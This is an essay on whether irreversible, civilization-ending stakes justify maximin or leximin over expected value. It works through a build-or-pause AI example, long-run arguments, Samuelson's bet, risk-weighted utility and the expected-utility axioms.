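# Whether one-off civilizational stakes justify lexical worst-case decision rules

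## What is being decided, and which rules compete?

Decision theory studies how people and institutions should choose when the results are uncertain. Its best-known rule is to maximise *expected value*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5, so someone who follows the rule and values every dollar equally buys the ticket at $4 and refuses it at $6. A popular defence of the rule appeals to repetition. Someone who buys thousands of such tickets at $4 will almost certainly finish ahead, because the wins and losses average out.

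A choice that could end human civilization offers no such comfort, since after a loss nobody remains to play again. Some people infer that expected value has no authority over a choice of that kind and that its worst case should decide. The rules they turn to, maximin and leximin, are *lexical*: one consideration decides first, the way the first letter does in a dictionary, and no amount of a lower one can outweigh it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of expected utility theory, describes a person who prefers two candy bars to one, prefers either to sudden death, and will not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a chance of the second bar. That person gives survival lexical priority over candy. (Taken seriously, the preference also forbids crossing a road to reach the shop.)

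One choice with civilization at stake is whether to build advanced artificial intelligence soon or to pause. Those who favor a pause fear that developers will fail at *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, and that a powerful misaligned system will then drive humanity extinct. But pausing is also dangerous, because a capable, aligned system might have prevented some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Either option could therefore end in extinction, which matters a great deal for rules that rank options by their worst case.

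### Outcomes, states, probabilities and values

A decision problem has options, which the chooser controls, and *states*, which are the ways the world might be that the chooser does not control. An option and a state together determine an *outcome*. Gustafsson defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the chooser cares about. If a government would mind extinction more when its own machines caused it, then extinction by AI and extinction by pandemic are different outcomes, and a table that gives both the same number omits a difference the government cares about.

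Probabilities measure how likely the chooser thinks each state is. For alignment failure they can only be degrees of belief, since there is no record of past civilizations from which to calculate a frequency. An option's outcomes together with their probabilities make up what Gustafsson calls a *prospect*, for instance "a 30 percent chance of extinction and a 70 percent chance of flourishing". A prospect doesn't specify which state leads to which outcome. This matters because two different rules are called leximin, and one applies to a table of states while the other applies to prospects.

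Values, or *utilities* in the economists' word, are numbers for how good the outcomes are. If v(o) is the value of outcome o and p(o) its probability under option X, then

EV(X) = Σ p(o) · v(o),

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes. In expected utility theory the numbers come from the chooser's own preferences: anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks prospects as if by the expected value of some such function. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Subtract 500 from every value, or double them all, and the options stay in the same order. Nothing hangs, then, on giving extinction a value of 0 and not some large negative number, provided the other values move along with it.

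### Build or pause

Suppose that the chooser has two options and distinguishes three states.

| | State 1: alignment fails | State 2: alignment works, but another catastrophe strikes if humanity waits | State 3: alignment works and nothing else strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Value of building | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of pausing | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A payoff of 0 is extinction, 100 is a future with the benefits of advanced AI, and 60 is survival with those benefits late or missing. "Alignment fails" means that a system would be misaligned if developers built it now, which is why pausing in state 1 still yields 60. In state 2 the AI would have averted the other catastrophe, so waiting is fatal. A fourth state in which both things go wrong would yield 0 either way and would not help to tell the options apart under any of the four rules below.

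The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. They are useful because they pull the rules apart.

**Expected value.** Building scores 0.30 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.65 × 100 = 70. Pausing scores 0.30 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.65 × 60 = 57. Expected value therefore favours building, even though it carries six times the chance of extinction. But if survival after a pause were worth 74 instead of 60, pausing would narrowly win with 70.3, and it is hard to be confident which of those values is nearer the truth.

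**Maximin** selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Building and pausing both have a worst outcome of 0, so they tie, and no other entry in the table affects the ranking. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that a chooser who follows maximin is strictly indifferent between any two gambles with the same minimum. If both 100s were replaced with 1s, maximin would still rank building equal to pausing, and equal to the original, far better version of building. If the chooser thinks extinction by one's own machines is even slightly worse than extinction by pandemic, the tie breaks and maximin favours pausing.

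**State-by-state leximin.** Leximin is the usual way to break maximin's ties. It lists each option's outcomes over the same states, compares the worst outcomes, breaks a tie by the second worst, and so on. In order from worst to best, building yields (0, 100, 100) and pausing yields (0, 60, 60). The worst outcomes tie at 0, so building wins on the second worst, 100 to 60. Leximin ignores probabilities, so building would win even if alignment failure were nearly certain.

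That sounds absurd as advice about AI, but less so in the setting where the rule was developed. Maskin, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, characterised it as a rule for "complete ignorance", where the chooser can list the states but has no idea how likely any of them is. Whether anyone is ever in that position is disputed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that decision-makers are ever really unable to assign probabilities, and he thinks every rule for choosing without them is terrible, including maximin.

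**Stochastic leximin** chooses the option with the lowest probability of the worst outcome, breaks a tie by the probability of the next worst, and so on. Building has a 0.30 chance of extinction and pausing has a 0.05 chance, so this rule favours pausing without considering any other outcome. It would still favour pausing if the chances were 0.0501 and 0.05, however valuable a good future would be.

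The definition of this rule in Gustafsson's book contains a slip, in both the printed and online texts. It ranks one prospect above another when the first has a "greater" probability of the worst outcome on which they differ, but the word should be "smaller". Taken literally, the definition favours the likelier catastrophe and even ranks a certain bad outcome above a certain good one. Easwaran, who calls the same rule simply "leximin", reverses an inequality in his formula for finite gambles, but he correctly explains in words that no chance of better outcomes can outweigh a higher chance of falling below some level.

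### Why the two leximins disagree

One version of leximin therefore requires us to pause, but another does not. Most of the disagreement comes from how the chooser happens to divide the states.

*Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) includes a principle called State-Individuation Invariance, under which splitting a state into two duplicates should not change whether one option is at least as preferred as another. The paper uses this principle to criticize the rule of giving every state the same probability. In its example, one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the other yields 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the averages are 5 and 4. If the second state is split in two, the averages become 4 and 5, so the ranking flips although nothing about the world has changed.

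State-by-state leximin has the same problem with the build-or-pause table. Suppose we split state 1 into two states, one in which alignment fails in a way researchers had foreseen and one in which it fails in a way they had not. Each option has the same value in both. Ordered from worst to best, the outcomes are (0, 0, 100, 100) for building now and (0, 60, 60, 60) for pausing. The second-worst outcomes are 0 and 60, so the rule now favours pausing. Expected value, maximin and stochastic leximin rank the options as before, because splitting a state changes neither the worst outcome nor the total probability of any outcome.

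A defender of the rule could insist on merging two states whenever each option yields the same outcome in both. That restores the original table and the verdict for building. But if pausing is worth 59 after a foreseen failure and 60 after an unforeseen one, the two states are no longer duplicates and stay separate. Pausing then yields (0, 59, 60, 60), and the rule again favours pausing. It seems strange for a rule about worst cases to make the decision to build depend on a one-point difference in a survivable outcome.

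If probabilities are available, a principled way to divide the states is to make them equally likely. Dividing the table into twenty states of probability 0.05 each turns state 1 into six states, leaves state 2 as one, and turns state 3 into thirteen. Building then has six zeros and pausing has one, so state-by-state leximin favours pausing. The two leximins always agree over equally likely states, because an option with more states that give the worst outcome has a higher probability of that outcome. Stochastic leximin could be seen as the older rule adapted to use probabilities.

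On Easwaran's account, maximin is most natural for an agent with no thoughts about how probable the outcomes are, while stochastic leximin comes from "a single-minded focus on avoiding bad outcomes". Someone who wants to pause AI because the risk of extinction is too high is already using probabilities, so they presumably have stochastic leximin in mind. Someone who says the probabilities are unknowable has a stronger case for using state-by-state leximin, but must then accept that this rule favors building in the case shown in the table as first drawn.

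### Three senses of "one-off"

"One-off", like "leximin", is ambiguous. It can mean that a choice is *unrepeated* (the chooser will not face one like it again), *irreversible* (nobody can undo its result), or *unpooled* (its result is not added to those of many other gambles, so good luck elsewhere cannot make up for bad luck here).

Ordinary choices can have one of these features without another. An insurer that covers one famous violin, and never covers another, makes an unrepeated choice, but it pools the risk with thousands of other policies. A surgeon who performs several amputations a month repeats an irreversible choice. A family with all its savings in one house has not pooled its risk, but it can sell the house next year and buy a different one.

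The averaging defence of expected value depends on pooling different risks, so an insurer can rely on the long run even if it never insures a second violin. Irreversibility matters for a separate reason, which is that a loss nobody can undo may also prevent any later gamble. In the build-or-pause example, extinction is irreversible under either option, but if humanity survives a pause, it can face the choice again. "One-off" may therefore describe building better than pausing.

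A one-off choice is different from a choice that the agent merely treats as one-off. Gustafsson uses *myopic choice* for the habit of assessing each choice in isolation, as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. A person who faces a thousand gambles can choose myopically in every one, but that doesn't make any of them one-off.

### The two arguments

The case for letting the worst case govern can be called the argument from singularity:

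1. What justifies maximising expected value is its performance over many repetitions.
2. A choice that could end civilization is one-off, so it has no such repetitions.
3. Expected value therefore has no authority over that choice.
4. In its absence the worst case should come first, as leximin prescribes.

The four axioms are meant to provide another defence of expected value, and if they do, the opening premise is doubtful. The step to leximin looks even weaker, because expected value has many rivals, most of them not lexical, and rejecting it would not by itself single out any of them. Even if the whole argument succeeded, the chooser in the example should build under one version of leximin and pause under the other.

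The opposing case is the argument from incoherence. It runs as follows:

1. Leximin violates at least one axiom of expected utility theory.
2. Anyone who violates an axiom is open to a money pump or a Dutch book.
3. A rational set of preferences would not leave its owner open to either.
4. So following leximin is irrational.

A *money pump* is a known series of offers in which someone's own preferences lead them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens his book with an example in which a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the professor holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together lose money whatever happens.

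Neither version of leximin contains a cycle like the professor's, so the critic needs a different money pump, possibly a separate one for each version. Gustafsson thinks lexical preferences of this kind are irrational, but he describes his own case against them as "almost a money-pump argument". The critic also has to explain why a series of offers should worry someone whose sole objection to expected value was that the choice comes only once.

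## Does the case for expected value depend on repetition?

The argument from singularity begins with the claim that expected value is justified by what happens over many repetitions. A theorem supports that claim, but the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a gamble that risks human extinction violates more than one of them.

### The law of large numbers

The *law of large numbers* concerns the average result of a long series of gambles. In the simplest version, the gambles are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, and they all have the same expected value, μ. Write Aₙ for the average result of the first n gambles. Then, for any margin ε greater than zero,

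P(|Aₙ − μ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

As a series gets longer, the probability that its average falls within any given margin of the expected value, however small, approaches 1.

Suppose a rescuer repeatedly chooses between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 10 lives in expectation.

| Number of choices | Lives saved by the certain option | Expected lives saved by gambling | Chance that gambling saves more in total | Chance that gambling saves nobody |
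|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.004% |

(In the last row a single success only ties with the certain option, so the rescuer needs two to come out ahead.)

Someone who gambles once will almost certainly save nobody, whereas someone who gambles 1,000 times is nearly sure to save more people than someone who never gambles. The average number of lives saved per choice becomes more predictable with repetition because its standard deviation, a measure of spread, shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. It is about 100 lives for one choice, 10 for 100 choices and 3 for 1,000. The total becomes less predictable, with its standard deviation growing from about 100 lives for one choice to about 3,100 for 1,000, and a lot of confusion about repetition comes from assuming that a steadier average means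 a safer total.

Repeated bets can easily fail to be independent. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* considers 100 bets that each pay $200 on heads and cost $100 on tails. If the bettor tosses a fresh coin each time, an overall loss is very unlikely. If one toss settles all 100 bets, the bettor either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, so the series amounts to one bet at 100 times the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of antibiotics. After one course fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread.

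The gambles also have to be roughly similar in size. If one of the rescuer's 1,000 choices put a million lives at stake, the other 999 would still average out, but the total would depend almost entirely on that one choice.

Even where these conditions hold, the law is a result about the limit of an infinite series, and people make only finitely many decisions. Schwarz, in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, illustrates the problem with a strategy that picks the option with the lowest expected utility in the first 10^100 decisions and the one with the highest from then on. Over an infinite series, this strategy has the same average result as always maximising. Nobody will survive to the second phase, so the limit alone gives no reason to prefer maximising in any series that a person could face.

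Schwarz thinks he can repair the argument by using the probability of doing well after a definite number of choices, like the 99.95 percent in the table. If the choices are independent and no single one dominates the total, the central limit theorem can be used to approximate that probability, even when the choices are all different. But then the case for expected value depends on how long the series is, and sometimes even a very long series isn't long enough. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite. A seller who follows expected value should therefore refuse any finite price for a ticket. The psychologist Lola Lopes simulated 100 businesses that sold tickets at $100 each, and after a million sales each, 90 of them were still in profit.

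A reader replied to Schwarz that people care about their total winnings, whereas the law of large numbers concerns their average. Suppose the nth gamble in a series costs $1/n, except for a 1 in n² chance that it pays $2n. Every gamble has a positive expected value, but wins become so rare that a player who goes on forever will almost surely win only finitely many times. The player's total loss then grows without limit, even though the average loss per gamble shrinks to zero. Schwarz answered that such series fall outside the conditions he had assumed, and he allowed that perhaps one shouldn't always maximise expected utility.

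### When a loss ends the series

If each gamble carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 percent. These numbers also appear in the last column of the table, where they are the chance that gambling never pays off for the rescuer. Repetition helped the rescuer by shrinking that chance, but here it shrinks humanity's chance of survival.

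Repetition can make a gamble worse even when every round has a positive expected value. The standard example is *gambler's ruin*. In Schwarz's version, a player starts with £1 and may repeatedly stake everything on a fair coin toss. Heads triples the money and tails takes all of it. Each bet is favourable, so a player who maximises expected wealth always accepts, and is practically certain to end up with nothing if the game continues. After ten bets the player's expected wealth is about £58, but the player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding £59,049 and otherwise has nothing.

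If the reason for maximising expected value were that people who do so nearly always finish ahead, gambler's ruin would be a reason against it. A defender can still judge a 1 in 1,024 chance of £59,049 to be worth more than £1, but long-run results don't support that judgment.

This also counts against the argument from singularity, which attributes the problem with expected value to a lack of repetition. The player in gambler's ruin can bet repeatedly, but the bets are not pooled, because a single loss wipes out every earlier win and prevents any later one. If humanity could take an extinction gamble a hundred times, that would be a reason for more caution.

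### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson doubted that repetition helps even when no loss is fatal and the bets simply add up. Over lunch, he had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

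The 100 bets are attractive because together they have an expected gain of $5,000, and the colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But he also claimed to maximise expected utility, and Samuelson set out to prove that he was being inconsistent.

The proof works backwards from the last bet. After 99 bets, the colleague would rather not play again, whatever he has won or lost so far, because he refuses single bets. So he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Someone who maximises expected utility and would turn down the single bet must therefore turn down the whole series.

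The crucial assumption is that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Over 100 bets, that ranges from $9,900 below his current wealth to $19,800 above it. Hardly anyone values money in the way this assumption requires. Thoma calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) that if an expected-utility maximiser refuses the bet throughout this range, then once he is $2,000 richer, an additional dollar is worth at most 0.2 percent of what a dollar is worth to him just below his present wealth.

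Samuelson warned readers not to overextend the theorem. Someone might consistently refuse one bet and accept many if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that this exception is more limited than it appears. For people whose aversion to a given bet falls as they grow richer, the level of wealth above which they accept a series of bets rises with the number of bets, so a person too poor to take one bet is also too poor to take a hundred.

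The colleague could have defended himself by giving up expected utility and choosing whichever option will more probably leave him better off. That rule fits both his answers and the intuition that 1,000 rescue gambles are obviously better than 1,000 certain rescues. But Samuelson showed that it can produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51 percent chance of winning $1 and a 49 percent chance of losing $100. Let Y be a certain $0, and let Z be a 51 percent chance of losing $1 and a 49 percent chance of winning $100. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But Z will beat X about 74 percent of the time, because X does better only when it gains $1 and Z loses $1. Someone with these preferences is like the professor who kept paying the dean to exchange contracts. Probably being ahead in the long run may be a good sign, but it can't be the only standard for choosing.

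Samuelson thought the colleague should instead have asked for 100 bets a hundredth of the size, at $2 against $1. His expected gain would still be $50, but a loss anywhere near $100 would be extremely unlikely. Insurance works the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it could lose, and its owners become safer only if they divide the risk among more people. An all-or-nothing risk of human extinction can't be divided this way. Humanity can't keep 1 percent of the gamble and sell the rest, unless one counts distant civilizations that face similar choices.

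Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, argued from their experiments that people who depart from utility theory in a single gamble may not do so in repeated ones. Later studies tested this with pairs of choices. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, one choice was between $60 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $100. The other divided both probabilities by four, giving a 25 percent chance of $60 or a 20 percent chance of $100. Expected value favours the $100 option both times, and under expected utility theory anyone who picks the $60 in one choice should pick it in the other. People typically choose the $100 option much more often in the second. Over seven studies with 2,391 participants, this discrepancy shrank when participants considered many plays, but it did not disappear. Repetition seems to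 push people towards expected value, although that doesn't settle whether they are right to follow it.

### Does risk aversion wash out?

If the colleague's preferences are reasonable, expected utility theory has a problem, and a rival theory might account for them better. The best-known candidate is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. In one of her standard examples, an agent in effect values a gamble at what the *worse* of two independent plays would pay on average. For Samuelson's bet, the worse of two plays is a loss three times out of four, so the bet is worth ¾ × (−$100) + ¼ × $200 = −$25, and the agent refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9, and 100 are worth about $4,155. (Thoma gives $4,004.56 for 100 bets, apparently because she approximated the binomial distribution.)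 So this agent, like the colleague, refuses one bet but accepts 100.

Thoma uses the example to argue against Buchak. People often make small risky choices, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, or whether to eat at a dull restaurant or one where the food is sometimes great and sometimes awful. An agent who follows *resolute choice* picks the best plan for a whole series of choices and then sticks to it. If all these small choices belong to one long series, the agent will accept nearly every small gamble with a positive expected utility. The risk aversion that Buchak wanted to justify then almost never appears in the everyday cases that motivated her theory.

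One could resist this argument by having the agent consider fewer choices at a time, but then the verdict depends on how the choices are grouped. The agent in the example refuses Samuelson's bets in pairs and accepts them in threes, so almost any behaviour becomes permissible with the right grouping. Thoma concludes that such a permissive theory gives little guidance and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

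Zhao makes a similar argument about morality. In his main case, 1,000 people have a deadly disease, and an official can either save 400 for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving all of them. Many people would play it safe. But if 100 officials face independent choices like this one, there is only a 2.8 percent chance that gambling every time saves no more people than playing safe every time. Zhao admits that this figure alone won't persuade risk-averse people, because being risk-averse means giving extra weight to unlikely bad results. He therefore argues first that unless people are "extraordinarily risk-averse", they will prefer the higher-value options over a long enough, "well-behaved" series of independent choices. He then argues that they should make each choice according to the best plan for the series. The series can be one person's lifetime of choices, or the choices of everybody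 who might follow the same rule.

The first step of Zhao's argument leaves out some fairly ordinary attitudes to risk. Zhao counts people as extraordinarily risk-averse if their utility falls exponentially, or faster, as their losses mount, and he thinks very few people are like this. But economists commonly assume that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, and so less willing as they get poorer. If such a person is risk-averse and nothing limits how much they can lose, their utility falls at least exponentially as their losses mount.

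Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* replies to both Thoma and Zhao. He grants that risk-averse agents often end up agreeing with expected value, and he offers theorems to support this, but one of them is too broad. It is supposed to cover any expected-utility maximiser whose aversion to a given bet steadily falls, or steadily rises, with wealth. A counterexample is someone whose utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−2x), where x is their winnings in hundreds of dollars. Their aversion falls steadily as they get richer. But each of Samuelson's bets multiplies the expected size of the first term by ½e + ½e^(−2), which is about 1.43, and the second term grows faster still. Both terms are negative, so adding more bets only makes the series worse for this person. The theorem needs a restriction like Zhao's on how quickly utility can fall.

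Wilkinson's main point still holds and is, if anything, stronger. Even when repetition eventually brings agreement with expected value, it may come too late to matter. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain option for up to 2,540 repetitions, and one with logarithmic utility needs at least 5,060 to prefer the gamble.

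He also claims that the worse-of-two agent would switch after only 11 repetitions, but the switch takes more than 300,000. Eleven gambles have about a 10 percent chance of curing anyone, so the worse of two such series cures someone only about 1 percent of the time. The agent therefore values 11 gambles at about 1.1 cures, against 11 for certain. The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on how much better the gamble is. In the rescue example, where the gamble saves ten times as many lives in expectation rather than 1 percent more, the same agent switches after 12.

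For civilizational choices, the most important exception is a single gamble that is much larger than the rest of the series. Zhao gives the example of choosing between a gamble with an even chance of saving a million people or none, and an option that saves 400,000 for certain. Expected value favours the gamble, by 500,000 to 400,000. The worse-of-two agent values the gamble at 250,000, so it chooses the certain option. If 10,000 coin tosses follow, each saving two people or none, they can add at most 20,000 to either side, which is too little to close the gap of 150,000. Wilkinson points out that lengthening the series doesn't remove the problem, because for any finite number of later choices, some earlier choice is large enough to be unaffected by them.

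Zhao, Thoma and Wilkinson hardly disagree about whether the case for expected value depends on repetition. Zhao concedes that his argument does not oblige anyone to maximise expected value in a decision that outweighs all their others. Thoma claims only that risk aversion disappears for small stakes. She thinks this is enough to show that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to expected utility, but Wilkinson replies that a moral theory most needs to be right when the stakes are enormous, as when a leader decides whether to start a war. He seems right. A choice that could end civilization is about the clearest example, and the long-run arguments give a moderately risk-averse person no reason to maximise expected value in it.

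They don't support a lexical rule either. Samuelson noted that someone at the very edge of subsistence might act as a "minimaxer", which here amounts to following maximin. Such a person would refuse his bet no matter how many times he offered it, because a long series can still end in a loss. Stochastic leximin likewise favours 1,000 certain rescues over 1,000 gambles, because the gambles leave a 0.004 percent chance of saving nobody. So neither rule is specific to one-off choices. Someone who wants expected value for repeated choices and leximin for unrepeated ones has to decide how many repetitions justify the switch. As the gambles are repeated, the rescuer's chance of saving nobody falls gradually from 99 percent to 37 percent to almost nothing, and it is hard to see where the switch would come.

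## Is there a reason to maximise expected value in a choice made once?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), imagined a man who draws a single card, which brings him eternal happiness if it is red and eternal misery if it is black. He may draw from a pack of 25 red cards and 1 black, or from a pack of 25 black cards and 1 red. He obviously ought to choose the mostly red pack, which gives him a 96 percent chance of happiness instead of 4 percent, but Peirce found it surprisingly hard to explain why.

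The difficulty came from Peirce's view that a probability is a proportion in an indefinitely long series, so a single draw by itself doesn't have one. If the man picks the red pack and draws the black card anyway, he can protest that he acted reasonably, but Peirce thought this would only show that his reason was worthless. A lifetime of choices doesn't remove the difficulty, because that series is finite too.

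Peirce argued that to reason logically, people must identify with an unlimited community, whose members will go on facing risks like this one indefinitely. A soldier who storms a wall expects to be shot, but he also cares whether his regiment takes the fort. The man with the cards needn't be that heroic, but he can imitate the soldier's attitude by choosing the pack that would be best for everyone who ever faces such a choice. Peirce admitted that nobody has any reason to think the human race will exist forever, so his account of logic rests partly on the hope that it might.

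That hope is awkward when the choice itself could end the community. If humanity gambles with its survival and loses, nobody is left to take the later risks that were supposed to make the gamble reasonable. Peirce's community also includes any other beings with whom we could communicate, but it would be odd if a government's reason to prefer a lower risk of extinction depended on whether such beings exist.

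Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 1* gives further reasons to distrust appeals to a community. Defenders of expected value think it applies even to a choice nobody else will ever face, and to people whose goals nobody shares, such as a man who wants only to eat as many corn fritters as possible. A community's gambles can also fail together. If there is a 5 percent chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone who maximises expected value works on deflecting it, there is a 95 percent chance that all their work is irrelevant.

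Putnam's more basic objection, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, is that Peirce gives the man the wrong reason. The man can receive eternal happiness or eternal misery only once, and he wants to know why he should choose the red pack this time. Putnam doubts that anyone facing torture would choose the better odds out of concern for humanity. He adds that if long-run success were the only reason to follow the probabilities, the reason would weaken as people grew old and had few bets left to make. His own view is that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from anything else. He borrows Wittgenstein's line "This is where my spade is turned" to say that he can give no further reason for expecting the likely result in a case that will never recur.

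Papineau (2008) also thinks that following the odds is a basic principle with no further justification, and his argument undermines the long-run defence of expected value. Even a very long series makes success only probable, so anyone who relies on it must still explain why a high probability of success is a reason to act. The rescuer who gambles 1,000 times has a 99.95 percent chance of coming out ahead, but goes through that series only once. If probabilities couldn't guide a choice made once, they couldn't guide the decision to begin a series either.

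So probabilities matter in one-off choices, but it doesn't follow that expected value does. Peirce's case has only two outcomes, and stochastic leximin also selects the red pack, because it has the lower probability of misery. Maximin does badly here, although people recommend it for exactly this kind of choice. It ranks the packs equally because misery is the worst outcome with either. Expected value and stochastic leximin select different options only when there is a third outcome, and the chooser has to decide how much extra risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for a chance of the best.

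### Four axioms

Expected utility theory offers a defence of expected value that doesn't involve repetition. It concerns how someone's preferences among single prospects should fit together. Write X ≻ Y if the chooser prefers X to Y, X ~ Y if the chooser is indifferent, and X ≽ Y if one or the other is true. Let pX + (1 − p)Z be the prospect that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z. The four axioms are then:

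- **Completeness.** The chooser can rank any two prospects: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged: for any Z and any p above 0 and up to 1, X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough chance of the worst can therefore be outweighed by a large enough chance of the best.

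Transitivity has the fewest critics. Putnam accepts it for preferences but objects to Completeness. He imagines someone who is torn between a religious life and a life of pleasure and prefers neither, but who would rather have a life of pleasure with a beautiful and responsive lover than one with a plain and unresponsive lover. If having no preference meant being indifferent, the religious life would be exactly as good as each version of the life of pleasure, so the two versions would have to be exactly as good as each other, even though the person prefers one of them. Putnam thinks the person hasn't yet decided who to be, and that someone who had settled every such question would have stopped growing. People might reasonably be undecided in the same way between two very different futures for civilization.

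Independence seems harder to deny. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated a closely related principle with a businessman considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. But many people violate Independence in an example devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Schwarz presents a version in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which the prize depends on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn.

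| Lottery | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

When offered A or B, many people choose B, since they will probably win nothing either way. When offered C or D, they choose C, which guarantees £1,000. But if a red ball is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If any other ball is drawn, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under Independence, anyone who prefers B to A must therefore also prefer D to C.

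Schwarz doesn't think these people are irrational. He points out that someone who chooses D and draws the blue ball gets £0 and the frustration of having given up a sure £1,000, whereas someone who draws it after choosing B had probably expected to win nothing. If that frustration matters to the chooser, the two £0 outcomes are different, and these preferences may not violate Independence. But one can excuse almost any preferences by redescribing the outcomes.

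### From the axioms to expected utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. The proof is easiest to follow with three outcomes. Let G be a great future, M a modest one and E extinction, with G ≻ M ≻ E.

1. Give G a utility of 1 and E a utility of 0. Among gambles that can yield only G or E, the chooser must prefer whichever has the higher probability of G. This follows from Independence, because we can line up two such gambles so that they differ only in a slice of probability where one yields G and the other yields E.

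2. Compare M for certain with the gamble pG + (1 − p)E. When p is 0 the chooser prefers M, and when p is 1 the chooser prefers the gamble, so there is a point at which the preference changes. Continuity rules out a jump. If the gamble were still better than M at that point, it would remain better with a slightly smaller p, so the change would have come earlier. The same reasoning rules out the gamble's being worse. The chooser must therefore be indifferent, and the p at which this happens is the utility of M. Suppose it is 0.6.

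3. Wherever M appears in a prospect, replace it with the gamble that is exactly as good, which Independence permits. In the build-or-pause example, pausing gives a 95 percent chance of M and a 5 percent chance of E. After the replacement it gives a 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 percent chance of G and otherwise E. Building already gives a 70 percent chance of G and otherwise E.

4. By step 1, the chooser prefers the 70 percent chance to the 57 percent chance, and builds.

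The 57 percent is the expected utility of pausing, and the same replacement works for any finite number of outcomes. If u(o) is the utility of outcome o and p(o) is its probability under prospect X, then X is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability Σ p(o) · u(o) and the worst outcome otherwise.

In effect, the proof turns every choice under risk into Peirce's choice between two packs of cards. No step assumes that the gamble is repeated, so the proof applies even to a choice made only once. It also gives Peirce's man a reason to choose the red pack, because he prefers happiness to misery and accepts Independence. Putnam could reply that it is now Independence he cannot justify further, instead of the choice of pack. That is still progress, because a principle that seemed to cover only the choice between packs now supports a method for comparing any number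 of outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage's 1954 version starts from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and uses further axioms to derive both the probabilities and the utilities. Carlsmith gives an example in *On expected utility, part 2*. A gardener wants to take a walk, but deer might eat the garden in the meantime, and losing it would be as bad as giving up ten walks. If the gardener satisfies the axioms and goes for the walk, they are treating the chance of deer as below 10 percent, even if they insist that nobody could estimate it. Savage's method is harder to apply to extinction, because it infers probabilities from which events a person would rather have a prize depend on, and nobody can collect a prize after humanity has gone extinct.

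### What the theorem leaves open

The utility of 0.6 came from the chooser's willingness to gamble, and it needn't correspond to any number of lives or years. Someone else might agree that a great future would contain a thousand times as many happy people as a modest one, but be indifferent between the modest future and the gamble only when the gamble offers a 90 percent chance of the great future. Both people satisfy all four axioms, but for the second person a modest future has a utility of 0.9 and pausing has an expected utility of 0.855, so pausing is the better choice.

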